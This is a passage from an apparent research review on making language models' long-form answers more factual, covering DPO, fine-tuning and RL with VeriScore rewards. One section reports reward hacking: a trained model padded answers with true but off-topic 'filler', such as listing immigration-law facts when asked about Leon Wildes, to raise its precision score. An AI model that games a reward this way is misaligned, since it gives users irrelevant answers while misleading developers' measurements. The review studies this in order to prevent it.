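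$$q(x)\propto p_M(x)\,e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2+\nu\,\delta(x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average disagreement, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes tokens whose disagreement is far from average, and $\nu$ keeps the average unchanged. Using the formula reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74% across six models. This shows that a better-informed model can help avoid many later errors, but not that the first error caused them, because the larger model's knowledge influences every token the formula changes. Correcting only the first false claim would better test whether it caused the later errors.

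### Where the two main studies disagree

Obaid ul Islam et al. and Zhao et al. both find that facts later in an answer are less likely to be correct. Obaid ul Islam et al. attribute this to the load of handling several requests at once and to momentum, meaning that a right or wrong answer tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Zhao et al. find that earlier errors have little effect and earlier text has none, and they attribute the decline to the model running out of facts it knows well.

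A model answering SLAQ's long questions can't run out of its best facts in the same way, because it doesn't choose which facts to give. But the question writer may have asked for the most prominent facts first, and both declines would then come from the order in which the facts were selected. The two explanations may also hold for different models. SLAQ's largest model has only 12 billion parameters, and small models may struggle with five requests that GPT-4o would handle easily. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of the preceding text but not the number of requests, so their experiment doesn't rule out an effect of load.

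The cause affects what training can achieve. If the problem is exhaustion, training can raise precision by making answers shorter. If models can state facts when asked directly but fail to state them in long answers, training on long answers could recover some of those facts.

### Paired tests of larger models

Tests on larger models suggest that some known facts do get lost. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats with about 4,000 long questions and more than 20,000 short ones based on Wikidata, a structured database. The questions cover people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. As in SLAQ, the long questions list the facts to include, such as the director, cast, release date and running time of *The Godfather*. The prompts for both formats also told the model to express uncertainty where it was unsure.

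The table shows two of their measures, in percent. The first is the share of facts stated without hedging that were correct. The second is the share of "known" facts that the model stated correctly, where a fact is known if the model answered the short question correctly at least once in five attempts.

| Model | Right when stated, short | Right when stated, long | Known facts stated correctly, short | Known facts stated correctly, long |
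|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 95.1 | 87.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7 | 75.3 | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.2 | 70.2 | 92.5 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 68.9 | 63.2 | 92.2 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.8 | 48.7 | 85.5 | 79.9 |

The share of known facts that GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B each stated correctly was 7 to 8 percentage points lower in long answers. Facts count as known based on the model's answers to short questions. This favours the short format, but it excludes facts that the model never got right. On the first measure, Llama 3 lost about 5 points at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the larger size didn't remove the gap. Claude's 11-point drop is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues' other figures imply that about 87% of facts counted as known in its short test and 75% in its long one, although the facts should have been the same.

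*AcuityBench* (2026) tests more recent models on a different task, judging how urgently a patient needs medical care, and presents the same cases in two formats. On 527 cases with a clear consensus answer, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85.3% of the time in question-and-answer format and 72.7% in conversation. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 10 points lower in conversation, GPT-5.4's was the same, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 8.5 points higher. Because the task requires judgement about a described case, these results are weak evidence about factual recall. But they show that format can still affect large models' accuracy considerably, and in different directions for different models.

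## Fine-tuning and preference tuning on factuality scores

Training a model on long answers takes the least compute when it is done offline. Researchers collect a set of answers, score each one for factuality, and train the model on that fixed set, so a slow checker such as FActScore has to run only once per answer.

### From scores to preference pairs

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tuned language models for factuality with DPO, a preference-tuning method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Their prompts covered 355 well-known people and 200 common medical conditions, and each called for a short paragraph. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model wrote ten biographies of each person and six answers to each of six questions about every condition.

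Tian and colleagues scored each answer, then compared every two answers to the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, dropping ties. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs without human labelling. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 on the sampled answers, applied DPO to the pairs, and tested the models on the remaining people and conditions.

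They tried two scores. The reference-based score is FActScore's factual precision, with Wikipedia as the evidence. The other score needs no evidence, because it relies on the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 splits the answer into claims and turns each claim into a short question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama 1 answers the question 20 times, and a simple word match groups the answers that agree. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the score for the whole text is the average over its claims:

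$$c(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\max_{g}\frac{n_{a,g}}{20}$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$, and $n_{a,g}$ is the number of answers in group $g$ for the question made from claim $a$. If 18 of the 20 answers are "the cello", the claim scores 0.9. The method uses the consistency of short answers to train a model to write long ones. It works only if a model that keeps giving the same short answer is usually right.

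The formula doesn't check whether the largest group agrees with the biography. If the biography says that Ma plays the flute and 18 of the 20 short answers are "the cello", the false claim also scores 0.9. The score therefore rewards a model for writing about things it answers consistently, and only indirectly for giving those answers in the biography.

The table shows the average number of correct and false claims per answer.

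| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical: correct | Medical: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, fine-tuning only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 1, DPO on reference scores | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 1, DPO on confidence scores | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2, DPO on reference scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
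| Llama 2, DPO on confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on reference scores reduced false claims by 29 to 69% and increased correct claims in all four comparisons, so the models did not become more precise just by writing less. The test biographies were about people who were not in the training set, so the extra correct facts almost certainly came from pre-training. Training on confidence scores removed about as many false claims from biographies but also some correct ones, and Llama 1 made slightly more false medical claims than before.

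The gains were smaller for Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences. DPO on reference scores cut its false claims from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography, but only from 5.5 to 5.3 per medical answer.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, so the models might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. To check, they paid people to rate answers from Llama 1. Human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85% for biographies, about as much as FActScore had risen on the same comparison. For medical answers it rose from 66% to 84%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 27 on FActScore. The improvement is real, but FActScore exaggerated it in medicine. The trained models also wrote in simpler sentences, and some biographies gave the facts out of chronological order, changes that claim counts don't measure.

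### Why more accurate text can make a model less accurate

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested whether it is better to train a model on text that is more accurate than anything it can write itself. They used Llama 2 7B and the task of writing biographies. Giving the model retrieved documents to consult raised its precision from 39.1% to 55.4% in their tests. They had it write biographies of 500 people this way, trained it on those biographies, and then tested it without documents on 183 other people.

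| Training | Precision | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuning on its own unaided biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on document-aided biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, document-aided preferred to unaided | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Fine-tuning on the more accurate text gave slightly worse results, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Using that text in DPO gave far worse results. The model wrote about 11 more false claims per biography than after fine-tuning on the same text, and slightly fewer correct ones. It seems to have learned to write in as much detail as someone with a document to consult, even though it had no document.

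*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge questions. When the preferred answers came from a model with a reference document and the rejected ones from the same model without it, precision fell from 49% to 39%, and the trained model's answers grew from about 5 sentences to nearly 13.

One explanation is that accurate text contains facts the model doesn't know, so training on it teaches the model to state things it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on short questions with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked it each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They classed 36% of the facts as unknown. For example, when asked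 "Where is Benedict located?", the model named various American states instead of Hubbard County. They divided the known facts into three grades, the top one being facts for which the model's most likely answer was right every time.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple regression fits the results well:

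$$\text{test accuracy (\%)}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. A model that learns a set of only known facts should score about 44%, and one that learns a set split evenly between known and unknown facts should score about 36%.

Training on unknown facts also made the model less accurate on facts it already knew. After 50 passes through a set containing only unknown facts, it correctly answered 56% of the test questions about the facts it had known best, compared with 96% when training stopped early. Training only on the facts the model knew best gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, lower than the 43.6% from training on facts it sometimes got right.

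*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* reports that fine-tuning on true but little-known facts worsened factuality by 5 to 10% on short-question benchmarks, even when the model had seen all of the facts in pre-training. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests this happens because a model that has stored a fact poorly can reduce its training loss by ignoring the name in the question and giving an answer that is plausible for anyone.

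These experiments use short answers because short answers make it easy to test whether a model knows a fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier studies of the problem focused mainly on this format. The biographies in Lin and colleagues' study fit the explanation, but the study did not measure which facts in the document-aided text were unknown to the model. The added detail could have caused the harm even if the model knew many of those facts.

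### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more specific account. They propose that a fine-tuned model faced with an unfamiliar question falls back on the kind of answer that its unfamiliar training examples had. A model can't work out the right answers to those examples, but it can still lower its loss by learning the best single guess for all of them:

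$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\mathrm{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

In this formula, $D_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The guess $P_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the same for every question.

Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on short TriviaQA questions, using three versions of the training set. The first gave the true answer to every question, the second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and the third used "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random. As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second abstained more. The third abstained at the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So the number of abstentions in the training data matters less than which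 questions they go with.

Applying this to long answers is harder, because someone would have to edit the unfamiliar facts out of each training biography. Kang and colleagues instead trained a reward model, a second model that predicts an answer's score. They labelled a fixed set of answers with FActScore, giving 2 points for each correct claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. With this scoring, including a claim raises the expected score if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true.

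A reward model can also hallucinate. If it learns from GPT-3.5's texts, which contain many true claims that are unfamiliar to Llama 2, it may learn to give unfamiliar claims high scores. If it learns from Llama 2's own texts, where unfamiliar claims are mostly false, it learns to give them low scores. Kang and colleagues call this second model a conservative reward model. They used each reward model to train Llama 2 with PPO, an online reinforcement learning method, so only the reward models were trained offline.

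| Training | Precision, biographies | Precision, film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two PPO-trained models wrote about the same number of correct claims, but the one trained with the conservative reward model wrote far fewer false ones. That reward model had learned from texts by Llama 2, the same model whose texts it scored during PPO, while the other reward model scored texts in a style it had not seen. Some of the improvement may come from this match rather than from the conservative reward model's caution about unfamiliar claims.

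Both accounts predict that a model's own answers make better training text than more accurate answers from elsewhere. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B reached a precision of 77.5% with preference pairs from its own answers and 59.4% with pairs written by InternLM2, a model from another family. Answers from a closely related model can also work. Tian and colleagues got good results training Llama 2 using answers sampled from Llama 1, perhaps because the two models encode similar facts.

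### Training on what the model believes

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) asked whether training text should be true or should match what the model treats as true. They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models with supervised learning, without preference pairs, and tested them on long-form biographies, plots, and definitions of medical terms.

The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself, which wrote ten answers to each prompt. Newman and colleagues split the text into claims and filtered them in one of two ways. The external filter kept claims that the matching reference text supported. The internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true based on the model's internal activations as it processes the claim. They trained the probe on a separate group of subjects. A language model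 then combined the remaining claims into a new text, or they used a refusal if no claims remained. To control for length, they kept the same number of claims in each version of a training example.

Their results for biographies by Mistral 7B are typical:

| Training text | Precision | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
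| The model's own, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| The model's own, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| The model's own, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on the model's own text with the internal filter gave the highest precision for every model in every area, though once by only 0.1 points. The external filter nevertheless produced more accurate training text. Newman and colleagues read about 100 biographical claims on which the filters disagreed. The claims that only the internal filter accepted tended to be less detailed, and most of the statistical tests confirmed that these claims were shorter. The internal filter may therefore work partly by favouring vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

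Training more than halved the number of correct claims Mistral wrote per biography, from about 19 to about 8 when it answered, or fewer than 6 if refusals count as zero. Errors also fell, from about 44 per biography to between 2 and 3.

Keeping claims at random raised precision by 24 points, about half of the full gain of 47. Newman and colleagues rightly conclude that shorter answers aren't the only reason for the improvement. But the model probably learned more than brevity from the random version, because the number of claims kept in each example depended on how many had passed the other filters. The training text was therefore still shorter for people the model had learned little about.

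### Labels for sentences

Newman and colleagues removed false claims before training, whereas ordinary DPO treats each answer as a whole. Gu and colleagues' method, Mask-DPO, labels each sentence and ignores the ones that would teach the wrong lesson. It keeps the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta[h^{+}-h^{-}])$, but changes the two terms:

$$h^{+}=\sum_{i:\,s_i\text{ true}}\log\frac{P_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})},\qquad h^{-}=\sum_{j:\,s_j\text{ false}}\log\frac{P_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}$$

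The sum $h^{+}$ runs over the sentences of the preferred answer and $h^{-}$ over those of the rejected one, and $s_{<i}$ is the sentences before sentence $i$. Training therefore raises the probability of true sentences in the preferred answer and lowers that of false sentences in the rejected one. The ignored sentences remain in the model's context.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions, using a model called ANAH-v2 to label the sentences. They paired the most accurate sampled answer to each question with the least accurate. For comparison, they trained the same model with Tian and colleagues' reference-based method, and with ordinary DPO on pairs chosen by ANAH-v2. They tested the trained models on 177 new questions, using both ANAH-v2 and FActScore, and on 183 biographies, using FActScore.

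| Training | New questions, ANAH-v2 | New questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore | Biographies, correct / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% | 16.8 / 31.6 |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% | 15.9 / 24.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% | 12.2 / 15.2 |

ANAH-v2 shows a gain of 28 points on the new questions and FActScore a gain of 6. Gu and colleagues take the rise in both scores as a sign that the model has not seriously exploited its training signal. That seems fair, but ANAH-v2 also supplied the training labels, so FActScore gives the safer estimate of how large the gain is. The benefit of masking over ordinary DPO is also smaller on FActScore, at 2 points compared with 9 on ANAH-v2.

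On biographies, Mask-DPO is only slightly more precise than Tian and colleagues' method, but it removed more of both the false and the correct claims. It removed about half of the false claims and 28% of the correct ones, compared with about a quarter and only 5% for the older method.

Work from 2026 focuses more on the quality of the labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) starts from ordinary preference data, in which annotators often favour a fluent or confident answer even if it is wrong. Its method, F-DPO, swaps the two answers when the preference label favours the less factual one, and adds a margin to the loss to give more weight to differences in correctness. Each answer gets a yes-or-no label for factuality, which suits a short answer better than a biography that mixes true and false claims.

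*EAVer* (2026) uses masking to train a checker instead of a writer. Its training data are 794 pairs of fact-checking records that are identical except for their verdicts. Only the verdicts count towards the preference loss, so the checker can't earn a better score by changing its searches or wording. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds DPO pairs from several flawed scores instead of one. It addresses faithfulness to a document, not recall, but the problem of noisy labels is the same. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of scorer matters for recall too. Ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2's pairs slightly outperformed Tian and colleagues' method, which uses FActScore's pairs, even when measured by FActScore.

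### New topics

All the long-form experiments tested models on topics they had not trained on, so the models can't simply have memorized the right answers. Gu and colleagues also measured which kind of training data helps most with new topics. Training on one question about each of 2,682 topics gave a precision of 69.0%, while training on the same number of questions spread over 894 topics, three for each, gave 65.0%. Topics close to the test topics gave 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for distant ones, when they measured closeness with the trained model's own representations. With representations from other models, the difference was under one point.

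Gu and colleagues suggest that a model stores topics as a kind of network, so training on one topic also corrects related ones, and that training changes the model's knowledge, not just its choice of words. As evidence, they sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the most accurate. The untrained model scored 47.8% with one sample and 81.0% with 256, while the trained model scored 70.7% and 94.1%. In mathematics, by contrast, *DeepSeekMath* found that training did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right.

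This evidence is weaker than it looks because the gap narrowed from 23 points to 13, and because the score is precision, which a model can raise by leaving out doubtful sentences. A model that had learned to omit more would keep its lead over many samples even if its knowledge were unchanged. Counting the different correct facts across all the samples would distinguish this from a gain in knowledge.

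Newman and colleagues also tested models on a different kind of subject from the one used in training. After Mistral was trained on biographies with the internal filter, its precision on plots rose from 13.6% to 59.7%, while the number of claims per answer stayed at 10 and refusals stayed under 3%. Shorter answers can't explain this gain, so it is some of the best evidence that factuality training can change which claims a model makes.

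But training on one subject can reduce precision on another. Llama 2's precision on plots fell from 47.4% to 38.2% after training on medical definitions with the external filter, and to 46.4% with the internal one. Refusals can also carry over. Mistral declined 44.5% of biographies after training on plots, compared with 29.3% after training on biographies.

### Larger models and longer answers

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main exception is the second half of Lin and colleagues' study, which trained Llama 2 70B as a general assistant. They compared their own recipe, FLAME, with a standard one that fine-tunes on 3,200 human-written answers and then applies DPO to pairs of answers the model has rated for how well they follow instructions. FLAME changes both steps, but only for requests that call for facts. It replaces the human answers with the model's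 own in fine-tuning and adds pairs ranked by factual precision in DPO.

| Llama 2 70B, biographies | Precision | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Same, then DPO for following instructions | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Same, then DPO for factuality only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| FLAME's fine-tuning only | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME's fine-tuning and DPO | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

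DPO for following instructions made biographies 22% longer and added more than twice as many false claims as correct ones. FLAME kept the added correct claims and avoided most of the extra errors. Compared with the standard recipe, it raised precision by 5.6 points, and a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to general requests 51.2% of the time, so the model was no less helpful. Limiting the factuality pairs to factual requests helped keep it helpful. In a version that started from the human answers, building them from every request instead raised precision from 45.0% to 46.8% but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%.

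These gains are much smaller than those of Tian and colleagues, but model size may not be the reason. Tian and colleagues trained their models only on the tasks they tested, while Lin and colleagues trained an assistant to handle any request. A fair test of the effect of size would use the same training recipe on several sizes of one model. The results show that the basic approach still works at 70 billion parameters.

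Offline training doesn't always shorten answers either. Tian and colleagues' models made more correct claims after reference-based DPO, and Huang and Chen (2024) report in *FactAlign* that their method got models to provide more information without losing precision. Newman and colleagues' models wrote much less, but they were also trained on short texts. Models seem to copy the length of their training answers, so researchers can influence length through their choice of those answers.

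Lin and colleagues also came closest to checking whether this training affects shorter answers. They tested their 70B models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored the replies with two measures of word overlap. Adding factuality pairs to the DPO step improved both scores. DPO itself improved only one of them, which Lin and colleagues think is probably due to differences in answer length. Tian, Gu and Newman and their colleagues tested only long answers, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only short ones. Kang and colleagues used both formats but trained separate models for each.

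## Reinforcement learning with a factuality reward

In offline training, a flaw in the factuality score can affect only how researchers rank a fixed set of answers. Online reinforcement learning is riskier because the model keeps writing new answers and receives a reward for each. If some useless kind of answer scores well, training makes it more common. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a model this way to write accurate long answers and describe several ways the reward went wrong.

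### Reasoning models make more errors in long answers

Online reinforcement learning had already produced reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers train them mainly on mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that don't reason first. They used six sets of prompts: LongFact, biographies, the hardest parts of FACTORY and FactBench, and the factual requests in FAVA and AlpacaFact. VeriScore counted the claims, and GPT-4o picked the more helpful of each pair of answers. The win rate is how often it picked the reasoning model's answer.

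| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets. QwQ stated more correct facts than Qwen 2.5 but also made many more errors, while DeepSeek-R1 stated fewer correct facts than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers, so a high win rate is not evidence of accuracy.

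Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code neglected factuality. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the models in each pair differ both in their training and in whether they reason before answering. Later tests suggest that the reasoning itself does little harm. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, also found more hallucination in reasoning models, but letting a model reason for longer did not raise the rate. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with reasoning off and with a high reasoning budget, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to 8.0%. That benchmark uses controlled probes, so the result may not apply to essays. Training may matter more than reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning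 and reinforcement learning together can reduce hallucination, while either one alone tends to increase it, though it describes the question as debated.

### Three terms in one reward

If training on mathematics and code neglects factuality, an obvious remedy is to reward factuality directly. For an answer $y$ with $T$ claims, of which evidence supports $S$, Chen and colleagues define the reward as

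$$R(y)=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y\succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}\,]$$

The fraction is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The logarithm rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model judges $y$ better than a reference answer, and nothing otherwise. An answer that doesn't separate its reasoning from its final text in the required format scores −1.

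The judge is the original model, Llama 3.1 8B. It writes a reference answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the one from the model being trained is better. It is instructed not to focus on whether the facts are correct, because VeriScore already measures that. The comparison is meant to catch answers that are less relevant or helpful than the original model's.

With $\mu=0.1$, winning this comparison adds about as much to the reward as four more supported claims in a 40-claim answer. Without the detail term, an answer that wins with 30 of 40 claims supported scores about 0.83, the same as one that loses with 34 supported.

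### Making VeriScore fast enough

This kind of training depended on the parallel version of VeriScore, which takes under five seconds per answer instead of about two minutes. Chen and colleagues trained the model on about 4,000 prompts and had it write four answers to each. Checking these 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each, but 22 hours at five seconds each.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for language models. Rajendhran and colleagues measured about 83 seconds per answer for extracting and verifying claims and 21 seconds for retrieving evidence. The original program extracts claims one sentence at a time, although it could process the sentences in parallel. Chen and colleagues submit all the sentences of an answer together, send out the search queries without waiting for each reply, and then verify all the claims together. This speed requires a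 lot of hardware, with eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B running on 32 graphics processors to handle the requests.

### What training achieved

Chen and colleagues first had Llama 4 write 7,000 training prompts, using real chatbot conversations and LongFact questions from outside the test set as examples. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers to 3,000 of these prompts so that it learned to reason before answering. They gave it two handwritten examples of this. In one, about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, the reasoning doesn't establish whether two or six people died at an earlier protest, so the plan is to mention "multiple casualties" instead.

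They trained one version of this fine-tuned model with DPO and another with GRPO. Each DPO pair contrasted a more precise answer with a less precise one of similar length, to stop the model from just learning to write less. The table gives averages over the six sets of prompts, with win rates against the original model.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
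| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The GRPO model wrote about 11 fewer unsupported claims per answer than the original model and 5.5 more supported ones, so it did not gain precision just by shortening its answers. The improvement was largest on the hardest FACTORY prompts, where precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2.

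The evidence on helpfulness is weaker. With GPT-4o as the judge, the GRPO model's win rate was 65.2% on LongFact, whose questions the training prompts imitate, and 59.8% on biographies. On the other four sets it was close to even, between 47% and 53%. These results still support the claim that training did not make the answers less helpful.

The table may also overstate the importance of GRPO. DPO and GRPO had almost the same precision, and GRPO's much higher win rate may be due to its reward, which included the judge's preference, while the DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone. A further experiment allows a fairer comparison because GRPO used only the precision term. Precision was 69.7%, about 2 points above DPO, and the win rate was 43.5%, about 6 points above. Adding the judge's preference raised the win rate by another 11 points, so more of the gain in helpfulness came from this change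 to the reward than from training online.

### True but beside the point

Without the judge, a model can earn a high reward for text that doesn't answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The model wrote that he was an immigration attorney, added that specific details about his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and many supported claims, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

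This is reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. Chen and colleagues trained models with different weights on the reward terms to see which terms encourage or prevent it.

| Detail weight $\lambda$ | Judge weight $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
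| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail without the judge raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often. When Chen and colleagues read the answers, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant. Such statements are easy to get right and to produce in quantity, so they improve both measures. Someone who looked only at those measures would have chosen this model as the best of the first four.

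The main model, in the third row, has a detail weight of zero, so the headline results use only two of the published formula's three terms, precision and the judge. Chen and colleagues also consider the fourth row a reasonable choice for users who want more detail.

Setting $\lambda$ to zero still leaves some incentive to write more because, as Amatya and colleagues point out, $S/(T+1)$ rises with the number of claims if precision stays the same. One true claim scores 0.5 and ten score 0.91, so a one-sentence answer can't earn a high reward. This may be why training on precision alone did not shorten the answers here, even though Chen and colleagues warn that such rewards can lead to brevity. The effect is slight for longer answers. Doubling an answer from 40 to 80 claims at 70% precision adds less than 0.01 to the reward, so this incentive probably doesn't explain why the supported-claim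 count rose from 23.5 to 29.0.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models trained with a different reward also avoided errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. A bonus for matching the original model's number of claims made answers longer, while a bonus for answers judged more informative had little effect. Neither fully resolved the conflict between accuracy and detail.

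Two sample answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show how training changed Chen and colleagues' main model. The original model's answer included the claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model's answer left out Quine and many other doubtful names and numbers. It added the hospital's address, but gave it twice. The new answer is more reliable, but some of its correct claims give the reader very little information, such as that the hospital can handle emergencies and that, like many others, it played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic.

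Amatya and colleagues looked for true but irrelevant claims, which they call filler, in biographies from a model they had trained with this reward. The reward rose with the amount of filler, because the precision term outweighed the judge's term. A model could therefore hack the reward by going off topic, as they conclude, but their comparison doesn't show that training caused theirs to do so. Filler appeared in 36% of its biographies, which is the low end of the 36 to 46% range across all the methods that produced long answers.

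### Attempts to repeat the result

Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gains. In their version of the original experiment, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual questions, while the number of supported claims fell by about a tenth on both. However, they trained for only 400 steps, a tenth of the published number, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward did not rise during training, so the model had barely begun to learn what the reward encourages. The result shows that such limited training isn't enough, but it is little evidence about the full method.

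Luo and colleagues also trained models with a VeriScore reward, as a baseline for their own method, and measured F1@K averaged over five sets of prompts. The score rose by 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Chen and colleagues used, and by 1.7 points for Qwen3 14B, but fell by less than a point for Qwen3 4B and 8B. These figures may understate what the reward can do, because researchers have less reason to tune a baseline carefully than their own method. Even so, the gains may depend heavily on the starting model. Some of Llama's improvement may come from learning to reason before answering, which the Qwen3 models could already do.

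### A reward built from the model's own knowledge

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes KLCF, a method from the Chinese company Baidu that avoids searching during training. It is based on the idea that a model learned most of its facts in pre-training, so later training should help it state more of what it knows and less of what it doesn't.

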